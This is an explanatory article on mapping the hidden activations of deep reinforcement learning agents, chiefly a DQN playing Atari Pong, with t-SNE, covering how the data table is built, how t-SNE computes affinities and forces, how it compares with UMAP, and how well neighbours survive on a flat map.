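# Visualising the hidden activations of reinforcement learning agents with t-SNE

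## Hidden activations and the data behind a map

A reinforcement learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. In most current agents, a neural network takes in the situation and produces an action, computing hundreds or thousands of intermediate numbers, called hidden activations, along the way. t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) draws long lists of numbers as points on a flat map, so that similar lists tend to land near each other. Its use on game-playing agents dates to 2015, when Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues published a map of the activations of a Space Invaders agent in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*. Researchers have since used such maps to look for signs of what an agent has learned, such as which situations it treats alike or whether it follows a strategy.

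*An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) remarks that papers in the field often include a t-SNE map of an agent's hidden activations. However, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorted more than 250 papers on explaining agents and found only three that were mainly about visualising an agent's internal representation, all of them on the same type of agent playing Atari games.

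### An agent, a game and a reward

Pong, the Atari 2600's table tennis game, is simple enough to show all the parts of the setup. The agent moves the right paddle and the computer moves the left one. Farama's *Pong*, a page in the documentation of the emulator that most researchers use, lists six actions: do nothing, fire, right, left, and fire combined with either direction. The agent gains a point when the ball gets past the opponent's paddle and loses one when the ball gets past its own. At each step, the agent observes the screen and picks an action, and the emulator returns the next screen and a reward of 1, −1 or, at most steps, 0.

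The game state is the full situation in the game at one moment, and the observation is the part the agent sees. The emulator stores the state in 1,024 bits of memory, which the agent never receives. The difference matters even in Pong, because a single frame does not show which way the ball is travelling.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each game state. It can name one action or give each action a probability. To compare policies one needs a measure of success that looks beyond the next reward, and the usual one is the discounted return, the sum of all rewards from time t to the end of the game, with later rewards counting for less:

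R(t) = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

Mnih and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so a point earned 35 decisions from now counts for 0.99³⁵, or about 0.70. The value V of a game state is the return the agent expects from there on. The Q-value of an action in a game state is the return the agent expects if it takes that action and then follows its policy.

Mnih and colleagues reported the Q-values for one Pong rally. While the ball was approaching the agent's paddle but still some distance away, every action had a Q-value of about 0.7, because the choice hardly mattered yet. A moment later, when the paddle had to move up, the Q-value of "up" stayed high and that of "down" dropped to −0.9, because moving down would have missed the ball and conceded a point. Once the agent had hit the ball past its opponent, all the Q-values reflected the coming reward of 1.

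Their agent, the deep Q-network (DQN), estimates Q-values from the screen. It takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from a small share of random moves (one in twenty when the team tested it). The estimates start out random. Training adjusts the network's weights to shrink the squared gap between the current estimate, Q(s, a), and a slightly better informed one, which is the reward just received plus γ times the highest Q-value in the next game state. To keep training stable, the second estimate uses a copy of the network that is updated only occasionally. The team trained on 50 million frames per game, about 38 days of play.

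This objective measures error only at the network's output. It contains no term for how the hidden activations should be arranged, such as whether game states with a low ball should sit close together or whether states where the agent is about to lose a point should form their own group. Any order in the activations is a by-product of learning to predict reward, which is why people want to look at it.

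### One game state through the network

The raw Atari screen measures 210 × 160 pixels in colour. To remove flicker, Mnih and colleagues took the brighter of each pixel's values in two successive frames. They then kept only the luminance and shrank the picture to 84 × 84. They stacked the four most recent pictures the agent had seen, so that the input carries some information about motion. The stack passes through five layers.

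| Stage | Operation | Shape of the output | How many numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | four grey pictures, stacked | 84 × 84 × 4 | 28,224 |
| First convolutional layer | 32 filters of 8 × 8, moved 4 pixels at a time | 20 × 20 × 32 | 12,800 |
| Second convolutional layer | 64 filters of 4 × 4, moved 2 at a time | 9 × 9 × 64 | 5,184 |
| Third convolutional layer | 64 filters of 3 × 3, moved 1 at a time | 7 × 7 × 64 | 3,136 |
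| Fully connected layer | 512 units, each linked to all 3,136 numbers | 512 | 512 |
| Output layer | one unit per action | 6 in Pong | 6 |

A convolutional filter is a small grid of weights. The network slides it across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position, so the same filter can respond to a ball wherever the ball happens to be. After each hidden layer a rectifier replaces every negative result with zero. The last two stages need no sliding. If x₁ to x₃₁₃₆ are the outputs of the third convolutional layer, unit j of the fully connected layer computes

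hⱼ = max(0, bⱼ + Σᵢ wⱼᵢ·xᵢ)

and the output layer then forms each Q-value as a plain weighted sum of the 512 results:

Q(s, a) = cₐ + Σⱼ uₐⱼ·hⱼ

The w, u, b and c are weights fixed by training. The list (h₁, …, h₅₁₂) is the activation vector of that game state at the last hidden layer. Every other layer has an activation vector too. The one for the first convolutional layer has 12,800 entries.

Just as two numbers locate a point on a sheet of paper, 512 numbers locate a point in a 512-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space. Every game state the agent meets becomes one point in this space. The distance between two points is still the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. Nobody assigns meanings to the individual axes. Unit 17 may respond to the ball's height in one trained agent and to something quite different in another because, as Such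 and colleagues point out, every training run produces its own representation.

### From a recorded run to a table

Researchers get the data for a map by letting a trained agent play and saving its activation vectors. Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) describe a five-step procedure in *Graying the black box*. They train a DQN, then run it and record, for each game state, the activations of the last hidden layer, the raw frame and some gradient information (how strongly each pixel affects the output). They then apply t-SNE to the activations, display the result and analyse the policy by hand. The recorded activations form a table with 120,000 rows, one for each game state, and 512 columns, one for each unit.

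Alongside the activations they kept the estimated Q-values, the action played, the reward, the time and whether the game had ended. They also extracted facts from the frames with code written for each game, such as the player's position or the number of lives left. A few rows for Pong might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Row | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | … | Unit 512 | Value | Action | Height of ball |
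|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.32 | … | 0.07 | 0.70 | none | 41 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.29 | … | 0.11 | 0.71 | up | 43 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0 | … | 0.95 | −0.66 | up | 12 |

Only the unit columns go into t-SNE and determine where each point lands. The columns on the right are for colouring or filtering the points afterwards. The value is the highest of the six Q-values, which the network computes from the same 512 activations that t-SNE uses to place the point. The height of the ball is measured from the screen, independently of the network.

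The analyst makes several choices in building this table, and few of them are visible in the finished picture. One is which layer to use. Most work uses the last hidden layer, because the Q-values depend only on it, but *Policy Distillation* (2015), which trained a single network on data from ten Atari games, mapped both the first convolutional layer and the last fully connected layer. Some agents have no single last hidden layer. Ape-X, a later relative of DQN that Such and colleagues trained for their collection, has two separate fully connected streams.

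Researchers also choose whose play to record. Usually they record the agent's own, including its random moves, but the network can process any screen, no matter who was playing. For one of their tables, Mnih and colleagues combined two hours of the agent's play with 30 minutes of a human's and ran both through the agent's network. The rows from human play record how the network encodes those situations, but they aren't evidence that the agent would reach them by itself.

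The amount of play behind a map varies widely. An agent that acts on every fourth frame of a game running at 60 frames a second makes 15 decisions a second, or about 108,000 in two hours, which is close to the size of Zahavy's table. Such and colleagues stored 2,500 timesteps for each trained agent, or less than three minutes of play. Storing so little was sensible for a collection covering 55 games, several algorithms and at least three training runs of each, but a rare situation may occur only once in three minutes or not at all.

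The map also depends on how the analyst samples rows from the agent's play. If the analyst keeps every decision, each input shares three of its four pictures with the one before it, so consecutive rows are near-copies. Zahavy and colleagues note that clustering methods usually assume independent samples and that data from an agent's play violate this assumption. The data contain thousands of rows from situations in which the agent lingers and none from those its policy avoids. At the start of each episode, the DQN fills the missing pictures with zeros, so the first few rows come from partly blank input. Any of these effects can produce a group of points on a map.

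### From 512 columns to two

A table of 120,000 rows and 512 columns holds over 61 million numbers. Plotting every pair of columns would take 130,816 charts, and a pattern that involves ten units at once might not show up in any of them. People want a single picture that shows all the game states together, where they can pick out groups and click on a point to see the corresponding game screen. Any such picture loses most of the 512 dimensions, and methods differ in what they are designed to preserve.

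Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces the number of columns while keeping as much of the variance as possible. It subtracts each column's mean, then finds the direction in activation space along which the points are most spread out, then the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first, and so on. Each point's new coordinates are its positions along these directions, and each coordinate is a weighted sum of the columns. Keeping the first two coordinates gives a flat map. This projection can bring distant points together but can never move two points further apart. When the first two directions hold only a small part of the total spread, the map loses most of the structure, which is the usual reason for turning to a non-linear method such as t-SNE. Zahavy and colleagues still used PCA to cut their 512 columns to 50 before running t-SNE, because the table was large, and Such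 and colleagues did the same. The 462 dropped directions have the least spread but not necessarily the least effect on the agent's choices, since PCA does not use the output weights u.

### The picture, the activation space and the behaviour

Suppose a map of Pong play has a group of points well apart from the rest, and nearly all the screens for those points show a low ball coming towards the agent. People draw three conclusions from this, often all at once, and each needs its own evidence.

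The first claim is about the picture. On this map, the points for a low approaching ball form an island. We can confirm this by looking, but it holds only for this drawing, made from one table with one set of settings.

The second conclusion is that the activation vectors of those game states lie closer to each other than to the remaining vectors in activation space. One can test this by computing distances from the 512 columns of the table, without drawing anything. It does not follow from the picture, because no flat map can reproduce all the distances in a high-dimensional space. For example, 513 points can all be equally far from one another in 512 dimensions. On a flat map, at most three points can be, so a map of all 513 must show some pairs as closer than others. A map may also fail to show a group that exists in activation space.

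The third is about behaviour: the agent handles a low approaching ball as one kind of situation and acts on it accordingly. Much of the literature is after a conclusion of this kind. Saulières files the mapping of internal representations under methods that explain an agent's policy, and the last of Zahavy's five steps is to analyse the policy. Yet even a perfect account of distances in activation space would leave the matter open, as the formula for the output layer shows. For two game states with activation vectors h and h′, the Q-values of action a differ by

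Σⱼ uₐⱼ·(hⱼ − h′ⱼ)

In Pong there are six such sums, one for each action, so at most six independent directions in activation space affect the Q-values. Two vectors can be far apart along the other 506 or more directions and still give the same Q-values. But a tiny difference along one of the six can change the agent's move when two actions are nearly tied, as they were when the ball was still far off and every Q-value was near 0.7. Only measurement can show how often a trained agent produces large differences with no effect, or small ones with a large effect.

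To find out how the agent behaves across the island, the analyst has to examine its behaviour, and the easiest way is to check in the table whether it chose similar actions or assigned similar Q-values. Even a perfect match would not show whether the agent's choices depend on the feature the screens share, here the low ball, or on something else that tends to accompany it. Finding that out requires altering the activations or the screen and seeing whether the agent's choice changes.

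## How t-SNE places the points

t-SNE takes the unit columns of the table and returns two coordinates for every row. It does not learn a formula that turns 512 numbers into two. It starts with all the points bunched together on a plane and shifts them, a little at a time, until rows that are close neighbours in activation space are also close on the map, as far as a plane allows. In the terms of de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, such a method is non-parametric, because it learns only the positions. The basic algorithm therefore has no way to add a new game state to a finished map.

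Hinton and Roweis (2002) introduced SNE in *Stochastic Neighbor Embedding* as a way to preserve which points are neighbours. They wrote that PCA mainly preserves large separations, and on images of handwritten digits it jumbled the boundaries between similar classes. SNE separated the digits 0 to 4 quite cleanly, but it was slow, and points tended to crowd together in the middle of its maps. In *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) kept the basic idea but made the affinities symmetric and replaced the Gaussian curve on the map with Student's t-distribution, which gives t-SNE its "t".

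### From distances to affinities

Let xᵢ be the activation vector in row i of the table and yᵢ its position on the map. t-SNE centres a Gaussian, the familiar bell curve, on each xᵢ and divides a total weight of 1 among all the other rows:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

The double bars stand for distance, and k runs over every row except i. The result is the conditional affinity of j for i, which is the probability of picking row j as a random neighbour for row i when each row's chance is proportional to the height of the bell curve there. The bandwidth σᵢ sets the width of the curve.

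To do the calculation by hand, suppose four activation vectors lie on a line, with A at 0, B at 1, C at 4 and D at 5. B, C and D are at distances 1, 4 and 5 from A.

| From A to | Squared distance | Weight, σ = 1 | Affinity, σ = 1 | Weight, σ = 3 | Affinity, σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | exp(−1/2) = 0.6065 | 0.9994 | exp(−1/18) = 0.9460 | 0.589 |
| C | 16 | exp(−16/2) = 0.0003 | 0.0006 | exp(−16/18) = 0.4111 | 0.256 |
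| D | 25 | exp(−25/2) = 0.000004 | 0.000006 | exp(−25/18) = 0.2494 | 0.155 |
| Sum | | 0.6069 | 1 | 1.6064 | 1 |

Each affinity is the weight divided by the sum at the foot of its column. With a bandwidth of 1, B accounts for nearly all of A's affinity. With a bandwidth of 3, C and D together account for about two fifths of it. The activation vectors are the same in both cases, so only the bandwidth determines whether A has one neighbour or nearly three.

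The affinities depend only on the ratios between the weights, so adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the affinities unchanged. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) uses this property to construct misleading maps.

### Perplexity and the search for a bandwidth

The analyst does not choose the bandwidths directly. A table of 120,000 rows needs 120,000 of them, and a width that suits a dense region of activation space would leave a point in a sparse region with no neighbours to speak of. The analyst chooses one number for the whole table, the perplexity, and t-SNE finds the bandwidth that gives each row that perplexity:

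Perp(i) = 2^H(i), where H(i) = −Σⱼ p(j|i) · log₂ p(j|i)

H is the entropy of the affinities in bits, a measure of how evenly they are spread. If all the weight in row i falls equally on k neighbours, the perplexity is exactly k. Unequal weights can give values between whole numbers, which is why van der Maaten and Hinton describe perplexity as a smooth count of the effective number of neighbours.

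For A at bandwidth 3, the three terms of H are 0.450, 0.503 and 0.417. They add up to an entropy of 1.370 bits, so the perplexity is 2^1.370, or about 2.6. At bandwidth 1, the entropy is 0.007 bits and the perplexity is about 1.005.

Now suppose the analyst asks for a perplexity of 2. Perplexity rises steadily with the bandwidth, so t-SNE can find the right bandwidth by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. For A, a bandwidth of 1 is too small and 3 is too large. The midpoint, 2, gives a perplexity of 1.73, which is too low. A bandwidth of 2.5, halfway between 2 and 3, gives 2.26, which is too high. The next midpoint, 2.25, gives 2.02, and a few more steps give a bandwidth of about 2.24.

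B needs a smaller bandwidth than A. Its distances to the other points are 1, 3 and 4, so its surroundings are a little denser than A's, and a bandwidth of about 1.71 gives a perplexity of 2. The search therefore rescales distance separately around each point. A distance of 4 in activation space is about 1.8 bandwidths from A but about 2.3 from B, so t-SNE treats it as shorter when measured from A. The finished map does not show these differences in scale.

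According to Bergam and colleagues, perplexity can range from 1 to n − 1 for n rows, and each value corresponds to a single bandwidth for each row. For the four vectors, the upper limit is 3. At that limit, a point's three neighbours count equally, so the affinities contain no information about distance. Van der Maaten and Hinton recommend values between 5 and 50, and most software uses 30 by default.

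### One affinity for each pair

The affinities so far depend on direction. A gives B 0.761 at perplexity 2, while B gives A 0.753. t-SNE averages the two directions and divides by the number of rows, so that the affinities of all pairs, each counted in both orders, sum to 1:

p(i,j) = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

For A and B this is (0.761 + 0.753)/8, or 0.189. The example is symmetric, so C and D also get 0.189. The remaining pairs get much less: 0.048 for B and C, 0.028 for A and C and for B and D, and 0.017 for A and D.

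Van der Maaten and Hinton considered using a single bandwidth for all pairs but found that an outlier, a row far from everything else, would then have tiny affinities with every other row. Its position would hardly affect the cost, so it could end up almost anywhere. The averaging prevents this by making each row's affinities sum to more than 1/(2n), so that every row contributes to the cost. An isolated activation vector therefore gets neighbours on the map even if it has no close ones in activation space.

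### Crowding, and the heavy tail

The map has its own affinities, which SNE computed with a Gaussian of the same width around every map point. This method suffers from what van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem, because a plane has too little room for moderately distant points.

Suppose the vectors around some point are spread evenly in ten dimensions. Doubling the radius of a ball around that point multiplies its volume by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so for each vector within a distance r there are 1,023 between r and 2r. On a plane, doubling the radius only quadruples the area, which leaves room for three vectors between r and 2r. To give all 1,024 vectors as much room as the first one had, the disc would need a radius of 32r, because 32² = 1,024. Vectors that were at most 2r from the point would then end up as far as 32r away. The limit of three mutually equidistant points on a plane is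 another form of this shortage of room.

Under SNE, each of these overstretched pairs exerts a slight pull. There are so many pairs that their combined pull crushes the points into the centre and stops gaps from forming between natural groups. In 2007 Cook and colleagues tried giving every pair a small background affinity on the map, which produced a slight repulsion. However, if a group broke apart early in that calculation, nothing pulled the halves back together.

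t-SNE uses a curve with a heavier tail:

q(i,j) = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

The sum in the denominator covers all pairs of different points. This curve, Student's t-distribution with one degree of freedom, falls off as the inverse square of distance, much more slowly than a Gaussian. The table compares how far apart two map points must be for their affinity to drop to a given fraction of its value at distance zero.

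| Fraction of the affinity at distance zero | Map distance, Gaussian (SNE) | Map distance, Student-t (t-SNE) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.52 | 3.00 |
| 0.01 | 2.15 | 9.95 |
| 0.0001 | 3.03 | 100 |

Close neighbours end up about the same distance apart under the Gaussian and Student t curves. A pair with a hundredth of the affinity can sit almost five times as far apart under the Student t curve, which t-SNE uses, as under the Gaussian, and a pair with a ten-thousandth can sit more than thirty times as far apart. Stretching moderate distances makes room for them and can open visible gaps between groups, but it also distorts the size of those gaps, since map distance is no longer proportional to distance in activation space.

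### The cost of a bad map

t-SNE scores a map by comparing the two sets of affinities. The score is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution stands in for another:

C = Σ p(i,j) · ln( p(i,j) / q(i,j) )

The cost function is zero when every q equals its p. If the four points sit on the map at 0, 1, 4 and 5, as in activation space, the q values are 0.199 for A and B, 0.040 for B and C, 0.023 for A and C and 0.015 for A and D. These nearly match the p values, and the cost is about 0.005. Swapping B and C, so the order becomes A, C, B, D, raises the cost to 1.38.

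The swap separates neighbours (A from B, and C from D) and brings together points that are not neighbours (A with C, and B with D). Adding q − p to every term of the sum shows how much each kind of mistake contributes to the total. This leaves the total unchanged, because the p values and the q values both sum to 1, and it makes every term zero or positive. The separated neighbours then account for 0.92 of the total, and the pairs wrongly brought together account for 0.46.

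The imbalance increases with the size of the mistake. A pair with p = 0.1 and q = 0.001, close in activation space but far apart on the map, has a penalty of 0.1 · ln(100) − 0.099 = 0.36. Swapping the two values gives 0.001 · ln(0.01) + 0.099 = 0.09, about a quarter as much. If the smaller value is 0.0001, the penalties become 0.59 and just under 0.10. The penalty for separating neighbours grows without limit as q approaches zero, while the penalty for placing dissimilar points together never exceeds q. Hinton and Roweis explained the smaller penalty as the result of wasted probability, since probability assigned to dissimilar points is no longer available for real neighbours.

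If all four points are in the same place, every pair has q = 1/12 and the cost is 0.39. This map shows no structure, but its cost is much lower than that of a map that separates the neighbours in each of two pairs.

### Attraction and repulsion

To improve the map, t-SNE calculates how the cost changes as each point moves. The gradient for point i is

∂C/∂yᵢ = 4 Σⱼ (p(i,j) − q(i,j)) · (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ · (yᵢ − yⱼ)

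and each step moves the point in the opposite direction. Every other point j contributes a force along the line between the two. If p is larger than q, the pair is too far apart on the map and the force draws them together. If q is larger, it pushes them apart.

The gradient also splits into two sums, one containing p that is always attractive and one containing q that is always repulsive. All the information from the network is in the attraction. The repulsion depends only on where the points currently sit on the map, and Böhm, Berens and Kobak (2020), in *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings*, find it remarkable that a force that does not use the data influences the picture so much.

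On the swapped map, A is at 0, C at 1, B at 4 and D at 5. The pull of B on A is 4 × (0.189 − 0.023) × 1/17 × 4, or 0.16. The push from C is 4 × (0.199 − 0.028) × 1/2 × 1, or 0.34. D has little effect. The push is stronger than the pull, and C lies between A and B, so the first step moves A further from B, its true neighbour.

### Exaggeration and local optima

Cases like this are common because the cost function is not convex. Many arrangements are local optima, meaning that no small movement of the points can improve them. Gradient descent stops at one of these, which may not be the best. SNE dealt with this by adding random jitter to the points and slowly reducing it. According to van der Maaten and Hinton, this required careful tuning and often several runs.

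t-SNE relies on early exaggeration. During the first part of the run, it multiplies every p(i,j) by a constant. The q values still sum to 1, so they cannot match the inflated targets, and attraction dominates. In the example, multiplying by 4 raises the pull of B on A to 0.69 and lowers the push from C to 0.17, so A now moves towards B. On a full table, groups contract into tight clumps with empty space in between, and whole clumps can move past one another to find a better arrangement. Afterwards the constant returns to 1 and the clumps expand.

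Van der Maaten and Hinton used an exaggeration factor of 4 for the first 50 of 1,000 steps. *Barnes-Hut-SNE* (van der Maaten, 2013) raised the factor to 12 and lengthened the phase to 250 steps, because clumps have less space to move when the map holds more points. Current software still uses these later values. Bergam and colleagues cite a proof by Cai and Ma that, in the limit, the exaggeration phase is equivalent to spectral clustering, a method that finds groups from the links between neighbouring points.

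A second aid is momentum, which adds a decaying share of earlier steps to the current one. The maps depend on these aids as well as on the formula being minimised. *Attraction-Repulsion Swarming* (2024) reports results for t-SNE with plain gradient descent on images of handwritten digits and small photographs. The maps were substantially worse than those made with the full set of optimisation techniques, even after careful tuning of the step size and the exaggeration.

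### Tables with many rows

Every step of the original algorithm involves all pairs of points, and Van der Maaten and Hinton considered it infeasible for much more than 10,000 rows. Zahavy and colleagues recorded 120,000 rows, which make about 7.2 billion pairs.

Van der Maaten's Barnes-Hut version uses two approximations, one for each kind of force. For the attraction, it finds each row's nearest neighbours in activation space and sets all other conditional affinities to zero. The number of neighbours is three times the perplexity, so at perplexity 30 each row keeps 90, and the number of affinities drops from billions to roughly ten million. The discarded affinities were already almost zero because of the Gaussian.

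The repulsion needs a different approach, because every point repels every other. Van der Maaten borrowed a technique from astronomy, where it speeds up the simulation of gravity between many bodies. The algorithm divides the map into four squares and keeps dividing each square into four until none holds more than one point. When it computes the repulsion on a given point, it treats a small, distant square as a single heavy point at the average position of its contents. A threshold θ determines how small a square must be, relative to its distance, to be treated this way.

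*Accelerating t-SNE using Tree-Based Algorithms* (van der Maaten, 2014) describes a version of t-SNE whose work per step grows with n log n instead of n², and reports maps of data sets with millions of objects. On MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, it produced a map in 645 seconds with θ set to 0.5, while van der Maaten expected the exact algorithm to take days. Raising θ to 0.5 did not measurably increase how often a point's nearest neighbour on the map was a different digit.

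The first approximation matters more than the second to someone reading such a map. If neither of two rows is among the other's 90 nearest, their affinity is exactly zero, and the forces do not directly depend on whether the rows are moderately far apart in activation space or at opposite ends of it. Long distances can affect the map only through chains of neighbours or the starting positions.

### What perplexity, starting positions and seeds change

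Changing the perplexity changes the affinities that t-SNE tries to match, so one can't choose between maps with different perplexities by comparing their losses. A low perplexity makes each point depend on a handful of others and can break a loose group into fragments. A higher perplexity gives more weight to points farther away. Hinton and Roweis showed that with very large bandwidths, SNE gives distant pairs as much importance as close ones and becomes a method for matching squared distances.

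The same perplexity also covers a larger share of a small table than of a large one. Ninety neighbours are 3.6% of the 2,500 timesteps that Such and colleagues stored for each agent, but less than 0.1% of Zahavy's 120,000 rows. A DQN makes 15 decisions a second, so 90 consecutive rows of recorded play cover six seconds of a game. If successive activation vectors are nearly identical, most of a point's neighbours may come from the moments just before and after it. The map will then show strands of continuous play, even if the network also treats situations from separate episodes as similar. Keeping only every tenth row, or raising the perplexity, brings in neighbours from more distant moments.

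The points' starting positions influence which local optimum the run ends in, and especially how the groups are arranged relative to one another, although they do not change the affinities or the cost function. Van der Maaten and Hinton started with random positions very close to the centre, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Böhm and colleagues started with the first two PCA coordinates, scaled down to a standard deviation of 0.0001, partly so that different maps of the same data would line up. Unlike a random start, a PCA start gives the broad layout some connection to the directions of greatest spread in activation space.

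The random seed determines the starting positions when they are random, and otherwise has little effect. Van der Maaten and Hinton warn that the map may differ on each run, although they found that the quality of the solutions varied little. They also see no great harm in running the algorithm several times and keeping the best map, which for a fixed table and perplexity can mean the one with the lowest cost. Some differences between runs are trivial. The cost depends only on distances between map points, so rotating or flipping a map does not change it. The axes therefore have no meaning, and neither does a group's position at the top of the map. A difference in grouping matters more. If a group holds together under one seed and splits into three under another, the table and the perplexity do not determine whether it is a single group, and the analyst should not base an explanation of the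 agent on it.

### UMAP and the balance of forces

Many recent maps are made with UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection), which McInnes and colleagues introduced in 2018. It usually draws tighter clusters than t-SNE, with more white space around them. Böhm and colleagues showed that the two methods are closely related, although their mathematical justifications look quite different. Both build a graph of nearest neighbours, pull linked points together and push all points apart. When Böhm and colleagues gave both methods the same simple affinities, which record only whether two points are neighbours, the maps hardly changed.

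UMAP balances the forces differently from t-SNE. To save time, for each attractive force it applies, UMAP computes the repulsion from only a few points picked at random, five by default. Böhm and colleagues found that this shortcut makes the repulsion much weaker than it would be under UMAP's own cost function. When they optimised that cost function in full, the repulsion dominated the layout. They concluded that UMAP's compact clusters are a lucky by-product of the sampling.

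UMAP's effective repulsion also weakens as the number of rows, n, grows. It falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, so the same settings balance attraction and repulsion differently on a long recording than on a short one.

Leaving t-SNE's exaggeration on for the whole run, at a factor of about 4, produced layouts that closely matched UMAP's for most of the data sets that Böhm and colleagues tested. On the handwritten digits, standard t-SNE showed ten groups with little space between them. At a factor of 4, the groups shrank, and digits that look alike, such as 4, 7 and 9, moved together. The map also became less accurate at close range, as the share of each point's 15 nearest neighbours that remained among its nearest on the map fell from 0.34 to 0.12.

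Böhm and colleagues tested t-SNE on 20 artificial clouds of points in 50 dimensions, evenly spaced along a line, starting from random positions without early exaggeration. Standard t-SNE drew 20 separate clusters but didn't show the line. With a constant exaggeration of 30, the line appeared but the separate clouds almost disappeared. They recommend standard t-SNE for fine clusters and local neighbourhoods, and stronger attraction, whether from exaggeration or from UMAP, for continuous change over time. The test is particularly relevant to recorded play because an agent's activation vectors may contain both kinds of structure, and an analyst who makes only one map favours one of them.

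## How well neighbours, distances and outliers survive

t-SNE's cost almost never reaches zero, so a map of a large table will separate some neighbours and put some distant rows side by side. Anyone who has both the table and the finished map can count these errors. It takes only two sets of distances, one from the 512 activation columns and one from the two map coordinates.

### Counting kept, false and lost neighbours

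The simplest measure is neighbour recall, the share of nearest neighbours that a map keeps. For each row, this is the fraction of its k nearest rows in activation space that are also among its k nearest on the map, and the recall is the average over all rows. A common choice for k is 10. With that choice, a map that places 2,500 points at random has a recall of about 10/2,499, or 0.004. A recall of 0.3 is therefore far better than chance, even though seven out of ten neighbours are missing.

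Recall treats all misses alike. Swapping a row's tenth-nearest neighbour for its eleventh costs as much as swapping it for a row at the far end of activation space. Trustworthiness and continuity take the size of each error into account. Trustworthiness penalises false neighbours, which are close on the map but not in activation space:

T(k) = 1 − 2 / (n·k·(2n − 3k − 1)) · Σ (r(i,j) − k)

The sum runs over every pair in which row j is among the k nearest to row i on the map but not in activation space, and r(i,j) is j's rank among i's neighbours in activation space. The factor in front of the sum makes a perfect map score 1 and the worst possible map 0. Continuity penalises lost neighbours, which are close in activation space but not on the map. Its formula is the same with the two spaces swapped, so r becomes the rank on the map.

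To see how the measures differ, suppose six activation vectors are evenly spaced around a circle, like six moments in a rally that keeps repeating. For simplicity, suppose the map is a line with the points in order at positions 1 to 6, which cuts the circle between points 6 and 1. With k = 2, points 2 to 5 keep both of their nearest neighbours. Point 1's neighbours change from 2 and 6 to 2 and 3, and point 6's change from 5 and 1 to 5 and 4.

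| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 10 of 12 neighbours kept | 0.83 |
| Trustworthiness | two false neighbours, each ranked 3rd on the circle: 1 − (1 + 1)/30 | 0.93 |
| Continuity | two lost neighbours, each ranked 5th on the line: 1 − (3 + 3)/30 | 0.80 |
| Distance correlation | all 15 pairs, circle against line | 0.45 |

The false neighbours on the map are nearly neighbours in activation space, so trustworthiness stays high. Continuity is lower because the cut puts a pair of true neighbours at opposite ends of the line. The last row of the table measures global structure as the ordinary correlation between all pairwise distances in activation space and those on the map. This correlation is weak here, even though the map keeps most neighbours.

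### Why a plane cannot keep every neighbourhood

Suppose one common game state is close to six others in activation space, and no two of those six are close to each other. No flat map can show this correctly. If all six points lie within a distance r of the common one on the map, at least two of them must be within r of each other, because a plane has room for only five points that are all within r of a centre and more than r apart.

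Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, prove that this shortage of room affects nearly all patterns of neighbours. They describe the data as a graph that records only whether each pair of rows are neighbours. A map preserves the graph at level α if, for some distance r, all neighbours lie closer than r and all non-neighbours are at least α·r apart. At α = 1, joining every pair closer than r on the map recovers the graph. At α = 0.5, non-neighbours may be as close as half of r, so they can be closer together than some neighbours.

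For n of at least 82, the theorem covers all but a fraction 2^(−n/5) of the graphs on n rows. Each of these graphs needs a dimension of at least

(log n − 2·log 2) / (2·log(8/α))

Dimension here means doubling dimension, the smallest d for which 2^d balls of half the radius can cover any ball. The definition also applies to curved and irregular spaces, so using one of them instead of a flat page does not avoid the problem. About log₂ n dimensions are always enough for α below 2, so the requirement grows like log n. If every row has the same fixed number of neighbours, the lower bound is slightly weaker and grows like log n / log log n.

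With its constants included, the formula gives only 2.5 for 120,000 rows and α = 1, which is too loose to rule out a plane. However, the packing argument behind the theorem does rule it out when applied directly to a plane. Suppose each of the 120,000 rows has exactly 90 neighbours, the number that Barnes-Hut t-SNE keeps at perplexity 30. In nearly all such graphs, any two rows are at most eight neighbour-to-neighbour steps apart. Each step covers less than r on the map, so the whole map fits into a square with sides of 8r. If this square is divided into 12 × 12 = 144 equal cells, two points in the same cell are less than r apart, so at α = 1 they must be neighbours. Since a row has only 90 neighbours, a cell can hold at most 91 points and the map at most 13,104, which leaves more than 100,000 rows without a place. At α = 0.5 the cells must be smaller, but the 529 cells still hold at most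 48,139 points.

How much this matters for activation maps depends on what "nearly all" means. Snoeck and colleagues count every possible graph equally, as if a coin toss decided whether each pair of rows were neighbours. They also show that recovering nearly any graph of n rows exactly in Euclidean space takes at least n/15 − 1/4 dimensions, or about 8,000 for 120,000 rows. But joining every pair of rows in Zahavy's table that are closer than some fixed distance gives a graph that the 512 dimensions of activation space hold exactly, so it cannot be a typical graph.

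The result for a fixed number of neighbours is closer to what t-SNE works with, but it also assumes that the neighbours are random. In such a graph, two neighbours of the same row are hardly more likely to be neighbours of each other than any other pair. When neighbours are chosen by distance, they are much more likely to be, which makes the graph easier to draw. Consecutive moments in recorded play also help, because they form paths. Paths, cycles and groups in which every row neighbours every other are among the exceptions that need few dimensions.

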